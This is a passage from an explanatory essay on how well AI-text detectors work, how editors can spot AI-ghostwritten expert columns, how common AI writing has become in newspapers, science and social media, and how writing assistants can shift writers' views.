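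General-purpose models have also caught up with dedicated AI-text detectors. In May 2026 people mocked the magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now catches as much AI text as the detector Pangram 4.1, and that it wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written documents.

### What detectors miss

The most relevant figure in the table for AI ghostwriting is Pangram's 30 misses out of 297. Epoch AI gave each model five real passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, and many people would set up a ghostwriter this way. Pangram missed 1 percent of the fiction, 4 percent of the blog posts and 25 percent of the scientific writing, including 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. GPTZero and Originality.ai also did worst on science. An older version of Pangram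 missed almost all the text from the fine-tuned models of Chakrabarty and colleagues.

Detectors can miss text from new models for a while. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its detector in May 2026, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. Rewriting AI text can also make it harder to detect, as *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found for academic texts. So if a detector doesn't flag a scientist's column, that is only weak evidence that the scientist wrote it. A flag from a good detector is still strong evidence that they didn't write all of it.

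### What the result measures

Many people misread a detector's result. "100% AI" means that the detector classifies all of the text as AI-written, not that its confidence is 100 percent. deBoer (2026) complains about this misreading in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, after a reader accused him of using AI in an old essay. Pangram had rated a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written with high confidence. When deBoer scanned the whole essay of some 5,000 words, Pangram rated it entirely human, also with high confidence.

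By deBoer's account, which there's no particular reason to doubt, the first result was a false positive. Such errors are to be expected when someone singles out a passage. A 5,000-word essay contains about sixteen 300-word passages, so an accuser who scans each one has about sixteen chances of getting a false positive, and detectors are less reliable on short texts.

A "mixed" result is weaker evidence than an "AI" result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. Both wrongly labeled very few of the essays "AI", but they made many more mistakes when "mixed" also counted as AI.

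Detectors like Pangram also assess only the wording. In September 2026 the investor David Sacks called AI detectors bogus after Pangram rated one of his tweets entirely AI-generated. Discussing the dispute, Ronacher notes that people who use a model as a writing assistant often get this result for posts that feel like their own. Such posts may express the person's own ideas in the model's wording.

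Desai and colleagues therefore asked models to judge the source of the ideas and the source of the wording separately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 97 percent of a sample of 860 documents. If that accuracy held up for op-eds, the method would be a better test of whether the expert named in the byline supplied the ideas. But the documents in which a person had written up a model's ideas were short stories, so nobody knows how well the method works on a professor who takes an argument from a chatbot and writes it up in her own words.

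### How often is a flag right?

The false positive rate is the chance that a detector flags text a person wrote. An editor looking at a flagged submission needs to know the chance that AI wrote it, which also depends on how common AI writing is.

Suppose that 3 percent of submissions are AI-written and that a detector catches 90 percent of those. Out of 10,000 submissions, 300 are AI-written and the detector flags 270 of them. The other 9,700 are human, and the number of false flags depends on the false positive rate:

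| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 270 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 270 | 97 | 74% |
| 5% | 270 | 485 | 36% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of AI-written texts, $s$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the false positive rate:

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

If a detector wrongly flags one human-written text in twenty, nearly two-thirds of the texts it flags here would be human-written, because AI writing is rare in this setting. That share depends far more on the detector's error rate on human text than on its accuracy on AI text. If half of all submissions were AI-written, about 95 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

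The best detectors of 2026 seem to belong in the table's first row when they give a clean "AI" result on full-length English prose. An editor who uses a free tool or counts "mixed" results could easily be in the second or third row without knowing it.

False accusations will happen even in the first row. The Decoder reports that Pangram had 120,000 monthly users in June 2026. If they scan a million human-written texts, the company's own error rate implies about 41 false flags, and professional writers can easily publicize theirs. We should therefore expect a few true stories of false accusation even from a very accurate detector, if it has many users.

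### Repeated flags

Several flags on one author's work don't settle whether a model wrote it, because a detector's errors on pieces by the same author usually aren't independent. If they were, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag three pieces in a row once in a million times. But suppose the 1 percent comes from one writer in a hundred whose natural style always triggers the detector. It would flag all ten of her columns, and an editor would learn no more from ten flags than from one.

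Real errors probably fall between these extremes. Visokay and colleagues found that the false positives of an older, open version of Pangram clustered within websites, perhaps because of the sites' page templates. Related detectors also make some of the same errors. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI texts that the open version missed, but only 4 percent of those the open version caught.

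Checking a text with a second detector gives stronger evidence when the two detectors work differently. In a test of the open version of Pangram and a perplexity-based detector on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, 5,278 pages were flagged by both, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero. GPTZero flagged 392 of 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and 10 of 500 that Pangram had cleared.

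### Are some writers more likely to be wrongly accused?

A low average error rate could hide a high one for some group of writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found this problem in several early detectors, which often flagged English essays by non-native speakers, perhaps because the language was simpler. Emi and Spero repeated the test on the same 91 essays and reported no false positives for Pangram, against 7.7 percent for GPTZero's updated model. In a larger set of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities, Pangram flagged 0.09 percent. These are Pangram's own figures from 2024, and the 0.09 percent is still about twenty times the overall rate it now claims.

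Experts who draft in another language and translate by machine may be more likely to have their writing wrongly flagged as AI-generated. For version 3.1 of its detector, Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.17 percent for machine-translated academic writing and 0.03 percent for academic writing in English. But the first rate reflects a single error in 600 texts.

Academic vocabulary might also raise Pangram's scores. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found moderate correlations, of about 0.35, between those scores and the share of long or academic words in a text. That could be because models use such words often, so it doesn't show that Pangram flags professors for their academic vocabulary.

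AI detectors are most disputed when they flag African writers. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Timi Olagunju argued in the *Pan African Review* that detectors penalise the careful, correct English that many African writers learn. If so, detectors should also flag the magazine's older articles. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) relays a test by the blogger Cremieux, in which the detector Pangram flagged none of 150 of its articles from before 2024, but flags rose steeply in 2025 and 2026.

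This seems a good answer to the strong form of Olagunju's claim. It can't rule out a smaller bias, because a true rate of 2 percent would still produce a clean sample of 150 about one time in twenty. Pangram may also have trained on some of the old articles.

### One writer over time

Cremieux's method works for individuals too. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so almost anything an expert published before then shows how they write without a model. If a detector rates the old columns as human and flags the new ones, the author's natural style is a much less likely explanation for the flags. A lecturer applied the same idea to a course, and *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* reports that Pangram rated all 278 pre-ChatGPT student responses as human.

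With a baseline, an editor can also look for authorship drift without an AI detector. For Ruth Amsel, the invented hydrologist whose column passed gradually to a model, an editor could group the columns by year and measure how much the style differs between years, for instance with Burrows's Delta. If any two years before 2022 differ by 0.3 to 0.4, a distance of 0.45 between a recent year and the earlier ones is unremarkable, but 0.9 needs explaining. The evidence would be stronger if the recent columns had also moved closer to what a model writes when asked for a column on the same subjects.

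Other changes need no software:

- **Output.** Amsel goes from two columns a month to two a week, with no change in her job.
- **Range.** Having written about rivers for years, she starts publishing on trade policy and school meals.
- **Personal detail.** The frozen gauge and the farmer who rang her at night disappear, and "many communities" take their place.
- **Errors.** Her usual slips vanish. Odd mistakes are surprisingly good evidence of a human writer. Fable 5.2 correctly judged that a person had written the prose of one story partly because of the phrase "mistook greatness with size".

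Published columns are a poor place to look for missing errors because copy editors remove them, so newsletters and social media posts are better.

Recent models can often recognise an individual's writing, which may offer another test. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 never-published anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and it named the reviewer of 55 percent of them. With recent public reviews that Pangram had flagged as AI-generated, the tested models named the right person only 1 to 4 percent of the time. If a model easily recognises an expert's old columns but never the new ones, the way the columns are written has probably changed. If it does recognise the new ones, that is only weak evidence that the expert wrote them, because a model can also attribute an imitation to the person imitated. Claude Opus 5.5 imitated comments by Reddit users whose writing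 it was very familiar with and could identify, and for 45 percent of those users it then attributed at least one imitation to the right person.

### Innocent causes of drift

Experts change jobs, get promoted and find new interests, any of which can change what they write about and how often. A new editor may cut the anecdotes and split the long sentences. The style should then change abruptly when the editor arrives, and only at that publication. A human ghostwriter would also change the style abruptly, though not usually towards a model's style unless the ghostwriter uses a model, which the expert may not know.

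It's harder to rule out that a writer has picked up a model's phrasing. Kate Gilgan, whose "Modern Love" column in the *New York Times* drew accusations in 2026, said she had used chatbots "as a collaborative editor and not as a content generator". Landymore, in *Study*, thinks it inevitable that somebody who constantly consults a chatbot could pick up its style. He offers no evidence, but it's plausible enough, and it would shift every measure of style in the same direction as AI ghostwriting does. One way to tell the two apart would be to check the writer's interviews and hurried emails, where no model is drafting. Somebody who has absorbed a model's phrases should use them there too.

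### Evidence outside the text

Drafts and notes are better evidence than any of this. A word processor's version history can show a column growing over several hours, with false starts, deleted paragraphs and a conclusion that moves to the top, or it can show 800 finished words arriving at once. A single paste is only a reason to ask for the notes, because the writer may, for example, have drafted the column in another program. A messy history is good evidence that the expert wrote the column. Somebody determined to cheat could retype a model's text slowly, but few people would bother.

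Another option is to ask the expert to defend the piece aloud, for example by explaining why it sets this threshold and not a lower one, or which study would change their mind. The judge who had the sculptor model a bust in court used the same idea. The answers can help show whether the expert understands the argument and will stand behind it, which are two of the things readers infer from a byline. But they're a poor test of who wrote the words. Landsberger, the nuclear engineer who signed a lobbying firm's column, could presumably have defended it very well, and a shy expert might stumble over a piece that took her a month to write.

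Druckenmiller's case suggests asking a simple question first. Newspapers that rely on detection software are less sure what they have printed. Megan Schrader of the *Denver Post* screens submissions with Grammarly's detector but is still certain the paper has unknowingly published AI-written material.

### The Jonathan Alpert case

Jonathan Alpert is a psychotherapist who often writes opinion pieces. On 25 November 2026 the *New York Times* published an essay under his name arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted scans from the AI detector Pangram that attributed more than 70 percent of it to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result and then scanned more of Alpert's work. Pangram attributed over 90 percent of the text in several of his other 2026 articles to AI, and all of the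 text in a few, including pieces for Outkick and the *Daily Wire*. It rated his articles from the 2010s, including a 2012 *Times* essay, as entirely human.

Alpert denies using AI for any of them. "I wrote the article myself," he told Harrison Dupré. He said the *Times* essay had gone through several rounds of revision with its editors, and that his articles reflect his own ideas and clinical experience. He also said he had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. He couldn't explain the difference between the old and new results, but said his writing had evolved over two decades and many editors had shaped it. He suspects some of his critics have political motives.

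The critics' motives don't affect the scans, and chance is a poor explanation for so many flags. Pangram doesn't seem to always mistake his style for a model's, given the results for his older articles. Those results would be weaker evidence if Pangram had trained on any of the articles, and articles from 2021 or 2022 would make a better baseline than one from 2012. His point about editors might explain the flags at one publication, but the flagged pieces appeared in several, and the editors at all of them would have had to push his prose in the same direction or use AI themselves. A few spelling corrections shouldn't matter, because Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. But some grammar tools now rewrite whole sentences, and a writer could accept many such suggestions and sincerely feel that the article was his own.

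All the published results, however, come from one detector, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. One scan by a different kind of detector would add more evidence than scans of ten more articles by the same one. The scans also don't contradict Alpert's statement that the ideas are his.

A model having worded the text would explain the results better than anything Alpert has said, but they don't prove it. The *Times*, which in May 2026 forbade contributors to use generative AI even to clean up or rephrase their writing, didn't respond to Harrison Dupré. Alpert asked whether writers are now expected to document their work in case they have to defend it. That would burden honest writers, but drafts of the essay would help him far more than an argument about detectors.

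### Estimating a share without judging any text

Nobody has to settle Alpert's case to find out how common AI writing is. Suppose a certain word appears in 1 percent of human texts and 11 percent of model texts, and that it turns up in 3 percent of this year's op-eds. If AI wrote none of them, the figure would be 1 percent, and if AI wrote all of them, it would be 11. The observed 3 percent lies a fifth of the way from 1 to 11, so AI wrote about 20 percent of the op-eds. With $h$ for the human rate, $m$ for the model rate and $x$ for the observed rate, the share $a$ is:

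$$a=\frac{x-h}{m-h}=\frac{3-1}{11-1}=0.2$$

Suppose a model wrote 200 of 1,000 op-eds, and a particular word appears in 22 of those 200 and in 8 of the 800 written by humans. The word then appears in 30 op-eds, or 3 percent of the total. It would be a very unreliable way to judge individual authors, because 8 of the 30 op-eds that contain it are human-written and 178 of the 200 AI-written ones don't contain it.

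The same correction works for detectors if we count flags instead of uses of the word. Visokay and colleagues needed it because their detector made more errors on web pages than on a benchmark. They had set the open version of Pangram to wrongly flag 1 percent of human text on the benchmark, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. They estimated separate error rates by language, length and type of site, combined two detectors and corrected for the errors of both. They concluded that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

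These estimates are accurate only if both reference rates are. Researchers usually take $h$ from texts published before ChatGPT and $m$ from texts they generate themselves. If people have since picked up the word from chatbots, so that 2 percent of human texts now contain it, the same observation implies a share of 11 percent. If newer models use it in 6 percent of their texts, the share is 40 percent.

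## How much published expert writing do models produce?

In August 2026, the detector Pangram labelled about 3 percent of guest columns in three national newspapers as AI-written. By another estimate, nearly 90 percent of biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of a model's help. Both estimates could be right, because a paper can count as model-assisted even if a model only tidied the English in one paragraph.

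### News articles

The largest count of AI writing in newspapers is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which Jenna Russell and colleagues released in October 2025 and later revised. They used the AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent "mixed", meaning that some passages looked machine-written and others human. The 9 percent that people usually quote is the sum of the two.

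Few of these articles are expert writing. Weather reports had the highest scores. Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3 percent of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent in larger ones. A few heavy users seem to account for much of the total among the smaller papers, because the average paper had 8.5 percent of its articles flagged while the median paper had 2.9 percent.

Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found only seven in which the author disclosed using AI. An earlier version of the study found five in a sample of 100. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI.

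They also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. Of the AI-generated articles, 41 contained at least one false or invented claim, against 5 of the human ones. One local newspaper ran an article about its own history that said it came out in print five days a week, when it comes out twice. The eightfold difference is far too large to be chance, but the models may not explain all of it, because newspapers that print machine-written copy may also have fewer people checking it. The check covered only news, so it gives no error rate for op-eds.

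### Opinion pages

Experts are much more likely to appear on the opinion pages. Russell and colleagues ran 44,803 opinion pieces through Pangram, all published in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* from August 2022 to September 2025. The share that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. The monthly share passes 6 percent during 2025 in a chart that The Decoder reproduced.

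That summer, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of the three papers' opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of their news articles, which made opinion pieces 6.4 times as likely to be flagged. The ratio was about ten at the *Post* and under two at the *Times*. Of the 3,420 opinion pieces, Pangram flagged roughly 156 as containing some AI text. It labelled about 86 percent of those "mixed" and only about 21, or 0.6 percent of all the opinion pieces, AI-generated. The "mixed" label doesn't show whether a model drafted the most important paragraph or polished a few that the author had written.

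Of the 9,863 authors in the sample, 219 had at least one flagged piece, and most of these were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, and the flagged authors included Nobel laureates, senators and chief executives. The rate for veteran columnists was under 0.5 percent. Science and technology, where readers depend most on the author's expertise, had the highest rate of any subject, with 9 percent of opinion pieces flagged in 2025.

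Four of the study's eight authors were with Pangram, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, and the company benefits if people believe AI text is everywhere. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, which is the best reassurance about its accuracy. At that rate, about 8 of the 267 pieces flagged in 2025 would be false positives. Pangram also did well in tests by outsiders. The conflict of interest seems a better reason to be wary of the headline figures, which combine mixed and AI-generated pieces, than of the underlying counts.

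### Guest columns in 2026

After the argument over Druckenmiller's op-ed, Albergotti (2026) used Pangram to check a month of guest columns in the same three newspapers for the Semafor article *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*. Pangram classified 10 of the 310 columns (3 percent) as at least 80 percent AI-written and another 40 (13 percent) as partly AI-written, for a total of 16 percent.

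Most of the rise from under 5 percent to 16 percent in a year probably comes from counting different things. The 2025 figure covers all opinion pieces, including those by staff columnists, which are rarely flagged. That sample has about 960 opinion pieces a month, and Semafor found 310 guest columns in a month. If the papers ran as many guest columns in 2025, guests wrote about a third of the total. If guests also wrote nearly all the flagged pieces, about 14 percent of guest columns already contained AI text in the summer of 2025. This calculation is rough, and Pangram released new versions between the two counts, but it doesn't support the idea that AI use by guests more than tripled.

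Albergotti was surprised at how little AI text there was, and guessed that quality and fear of embarrassment kept the number down. The amount is indeed low compared with the rest of the web. A Pew Research Center study of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026 found evidence of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out (Fortune, 2026).

One of the ten columns was by Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist and the provost of Dartmouth. Pangram rated it 100 percent AI-written. Schnell told Semafor that the essay was based on his own thinking and that he then used ChatGPT "to refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. The *Post* also put it through several rounds of editing. If this account is right, the column got that rating even though Schnell had worked out the argument himself before ChatGPT refined parts of it.

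### Politicians' op-eds

*New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (New York Focus, 2026) reported a far higher rate. Reporters checked 54 opinion pieces by New York elected officials published since 1 May 2026 in City & State, the Albany *Times Union* and the New York *Daily News*. Pangram detected AI text in 28 of them, and none carried a disclosure.

The reporters then asked the politicians whether they had used AI, which makes this the most informative of the newspaper counts despite its small size. Nine acknowledged that they or a co-author had, for ten pieces in all. Four denied it, five couldn't say because so many people had worked on the text, and nine didn't respond.

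Their explanations cover most of the range from correcting commas to writing the column:

- Adrienne Adams, a candidate for lieutenant governor, had a team that used AI to compile and summarise her public comments and transcripts of interviews with her.
- Frank Morano, a city councilman, used ChatGPT to "organize and refine" his ideas about legalising cats in corner shops, and then edited the result with his staff.
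- Landon Dais, a state assemblyman, had an office that used AI to shorten a piece after the *Daily News* asked for a cut of more than 800 words.
- Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the state senate's technology committee, signed a piece in which Pangram flagged one paragraph. Her spokesperson said that an outside contributor had used AI.

All four count equally towards the 28, although readers probably lost little in the Adams case, where the model worked from things she had said.

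Aides wrote many of these politicians' columns before ChatGPT existed, so the model has often replaced an aide's writing rather than the politician's. That is a good reason not to apply the 52 percent figure to professors, most of whom had no aide writing for them.

Akum Norder, an editor at the *Times Union*, hadn't suspected the flagged column by Albany's mayor. The first draft had punctuation errors, and the piece resembled four earlier ones the mayor had submitted. Both would normally suggest a human author, but the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems unless somebody knows how the mayor's office produced the other four.

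### Ten reporters over time

To find out how individual writers change, Russell and colleagues picked ten reporters, nine of whom had at least ten years' experience. They collected as many of the reporters' online articles as they could, 20,132 in all, and ran them through Pangram.

| Year | Share of the ten reporters' articles flagged |
|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | About 0% |
| 2023 | 15.7% |
| 2024 | 36.1% |
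| 2025 | 40.4% |

Reporters vary widely around the average. The flagged share of one reporter's articles rose from zero in 2022 to about 2 percent in 2025, while the most prolific reporter's share rose from zero to 90 percent. Most of the flagged articles were AI-generated throughout, whereas most flagged op-eds mixed human and AI writing. In the study's side-by-side excerpts, the later articles name fewer people and places and use vaguer dates. None of the ten reporters disclosed any AI use to readers, and those Russell and colleagues emailed did not reply.

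This is the closest anyone has come to measuring authorship drift. It shows that drift can go a long way without readers being told. But it can't show how common drift is, because Russell and colleagues chose these reporters for having at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. The figures also leave out the early stages of drift, since a reporter who has a model fix commas one year and trim paragraphs the next may have no flagged articles in either year.

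### Scientific papers

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the highest estimate for any kind of expert writing. It uses 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 and a list of 379 words that had suddenly become more common by 2024, including showy words such as "delves" and plain ones such as "these". For each word, the paper extends the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often human authors would have used the word later.

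In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against a predicted 33 percent. Suppose that every abstract a model worked on contains the word, so that the model rate $m$ in the earlier formula is 1. The share of model-assisted abstracts is then:

$$a=\frac{x-h}{1-h}=\frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 0.25$$

Many model-assisted abstracts don't contain "these", so the true share must be higher than 25 percent. To estimate it more closely, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contain at least one word from a set large enough that nearly every model-assisted paper should include one. For full papers, this gave estimates of 19 percent in 2023, 52 percent in 2024, 77 percent in 2025 and 89 percent in December 2025.

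In other words, papers that avoid all the chosen words had become about a ninth as common as the old trend predicted. Some of that drop may come from researchers who picked up the words without using a model, which would inflate the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues think that such borrowing is smaller and slower than direct editing by models. They also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70 percent of respondents were using models for writing assistance in mid-2025. The 89 percent figure may be too high, but the true share still seems to be a clear majority.

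Older figures of 12 to 16 percent for 2024 are out of date, and they were too low even then. They came from the gap between a word's observed and predicted use, which is 17 percentage points for "these", and that gap gives only a minimum for the share of writing that models produce.

Much of this help is probably with English. The 2025 estimate was 37 percent for countries where most people speak English natively and 72 percent for the rest, with the United Kingdom at 28 percent and South Korea at 85. But researchers also used models for more than the routine parts of their papers. In December 2025, 68 percent of 255-word passages from the Discussion section, where authors say what their results mean, showed signs of model use, compared with 32 percent of equally long passages from the Methods section.

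Estimates for other fields are lower. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) analyzed titles and abstracts of computer science preprints using Pangram and a statistical estimate based on adjectives. They separated review papers, including surveys and position papers, from the rest. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used shifts in word frequency. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) used a classifier on summaries of projects funded by Japanese public research grants.

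| Text | Period | Method | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, full text | 2025 | Word frequencies | 77% |
| Biomedical papers, abstracts | 2025 | Word frequencies | 53% |
| Computer science reviews, abstracts | 2025 | Pangram | 43% |
| | | Adjectives | 28% |
| Other computer science papers, abstracts | 2025 | Pangram | 23% |
| | | Adjectives | 19% |
| Civil engineering abstracts | 2025 | Word frequencies | 27% |
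| Japanese grant summaries (12,101) | Fiscal 2026 | Classifier | 19% |

The biomedical and computer science figures come from different kinds of text and different methods, so they don't show that biomedical researchers use models two or three times as much as computer scientists. A full paper offers many more chances to use a model than an abstract does. The biomedical method is also designed to detect any help from a model, while a detector flags text that reads as machine-written and may miss light editing. The civil engineering figure is based on a gap in word use, so it is probably too low for the same reason as the older biomedical figures.

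The reviews and position papers in Elazar and Antoniak's study are the closest thing in the table to public commentary, since they mostly assess other people's work. They were flagged almost twice as often as other papers. The gap between the 43 and 28 percent estimates also gives a fair idea of how much an estimate can depend on the method, even within one study.

### Peer reviews and letters

Journals and conferences ask chosen experts for peer reviews, but rarely reveal their names to the people whose papers they review. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) cites Pangram's analysis of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Pangram classed 43 percent as entirely human, 22 percent as lightly edited by AI, 9 percent as moderately edited, 4 percent as heavily edited and 21 percent as fully AI-generated. By this analysis,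 AI had some part in 57 percent of the reviews, if even light editing counts.

A count at another machine learning conference, ICML 2026, put the figure at about 1 percent. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) explains that the organisers used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use a model but used one anyway. The two results are compatible because the watermark was meant to catch only those reviewers, and they could avoid it by not giving the model the file.

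For letters to medical journals, the evidence comes from how many letters people publish, not how the letters are worded. *Pandora's Box* recounts that Carlos Chaccour and Matthew Rudd became suspicious when a letter criticising their malaria paper cited their earlier work for claims it didn't support. With others, they went through more than 730,000 letters from the past 20 years. *Robot pen pals*, by Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, reports that a small group of authors moved from the bottom 5 percent by output in 2005 to 2022 to the top 5 percent in 2023 to 2025. According to Journal Metrics, this group made up 3 percent of active authors and wrote 22 percent of the letters. McGill University reports that one of them published no letters in 2023 and 234 in 2024.

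It is hard to think of an explanation other than model use for 234 letters in a year. The 22 percent figure is the share of letters by suddenly prolific authors, some of whom may have written a few themselves. It also leaves out everyone who used a model to write a single letter.

### Professional posts and newsletters

Many professionals publish most of their opinions on LinkedIn. According to 404 Media, Pangram asked users of its browser extension to share their results, and collected about a million posts they had scrolled past on five platforms. For April to June 2026, The Decoder reports that Pangram classed 41 percent of LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words as fully AI-generated. The share for posts of that length was 31 percent on Medium, 29 percent on X, 13 percent on Reddit and 10 percent on Substack.

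Pangram's competitor Originality.ai got a figure twice as high for LinkedIn, reporting in *AI Studies* that 81.2 percent of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 were "Likely AI". Its sample was limited to posts of at least 100 words on nine chosen topics, and "Likely AI" is a looser category than "fully AI-generated". In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai also mislabeled more human writing as AI than Pangram did. Pangram's sample is biased too, because people who install an AI detector may not follow typical accounts. Both companies also sell detectors. Their figures safely support little more than the conclusion that models write a large share of long LinkedIn posts and a much smaller share of what people read on Substack.

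### Named experts

None of these studies started from a list of experts. Semafor's count of guest columnists includes politicians and billionaires as well as professors, and many LinkedIn users are recruiters. The best available figures for named experts writing for the general public are therefore approximate. In August 2026, about one in six guest columns at three leading American newspapers contained AI text, and about one in thirty was mostly AI-written. Both figures may be too low for scientists, because detectors miss more AI-written text when a model imitates a scientist's own writing.

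Regional papers, trade magazines and newspapers outside the United States could be quite different, and the New York result suggests that some are. The counts also cover only what editors accepted. If editors reject much of the AI text they receive, experts use models for op-eds more than the counts suggest.

A low share of AI text doesn't mean that experts wrote the rest. Pangram would have correctly rated the nuclear industry's ghostwritten column under Sheldon Landsberger's name as human. Albergotti allows for this when he says that 260 of the 310 guests used their own brains "or perhaps the brains of an underling". Nobody knows how many expert columns had a human ghostwriter in, say, 2021, so it's also unknown how much of today's AI text replaced experts' own writing rather than a press officer's.

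## Does the text still say what the expert thinks?

Experts who publish a model's prose tend to defend it by saying that the ideas are theirs and that they approved the result, even if the words are the machine's. Stanley Druckenmiller told a reporter, "It's my message," and said he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions. Santiago Schnell, the Dartmouth provost whose column Pangram flagged, said that he develops the arguments, does the research and decides what goes into the final text. He later resigned after an investigation by the college. In *Feels like thinking*, Requarth (2026) presents the two defences together and asks whether a person can even know that an idea is their own.

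If an expert reads a draft closely, cuts whatever she doesn't believe and signs the rest, readers are right to infer that she holds the views in it. But this only works if she notices the claims that aren't hers, and she can miss one in a fairly ordinary way. The model supplies a claim that she hadn't thought of but that reads well and sounds informed. She asks herself whether she disagrees, finds that she doesn't, and leaves it in. Some weeks later she remembers the claim but not where it came from, and takes it for her own. This can happen without anyone lying, and even if the claim is true.

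### Reading instead of thinking

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people come to accept a model's suggestions in *Reactive Writers*. Nineteen people each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant built on a GPT-3-based model that offered to continue the text whenever they paused for a second or two. The assistant had been instructed to take one side. Right after each person finished, the researchers replayed the session and asked the writer what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

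People normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. These writers often saw a suggestion first and judged that instead. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. Most accepted whatever they broadly agreed with, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict their argument. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another took the polished sentences as a sign that their writer had researched the subject. The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete the text later.

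Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an older experiment. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. So a writer can reject a model's sentence and still take up its subject. An expert who asks for a complete draft is probably more open to this influence, because the draft already covers a full set of topics when she starts reading, unless she has worked out her argument beforehand.

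### When the suggestion changes the writer's mind

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 1,506 participants an assistant that argued for or against social media. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as those who wrote without one. Their answers to a later survey also shifted toward the assistant's view.

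Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. The abstract appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a 1-to-5 scale, even when they didn't accept its text. Most noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own attitude. Warning participants about possible bias made no meaningful difference.

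Half a point is an eighth of the scale, which is a lot for a short writing task. But the researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so an ordinary chatbot that an expert uses to write a column would probably have a weaker effect.

These results create an odd problem for the approval defence. If the draft has shifted the expert's opinion, she approves it sincerely, and it does say what she now thinks. Books and colleagues change people's minds too, and nobody calls a column dishonest for that. Readers want experts to change their minds for good reasons. But an expert who picks up an argument from a colleague over lunch knows where it came from. If the colleague works for a levee contractor, she can check the argument with that in mind. If she doesn't notice that a draft has influenced her, she has no reason to check that influence.

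### What people will sign

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing approval directly. In its main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph on each proposition. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then generated a new paragraph from one of these three responses, and the participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

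They changed it only 23 percent of the time, and most of the changes were minor. In 63 percent of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own.

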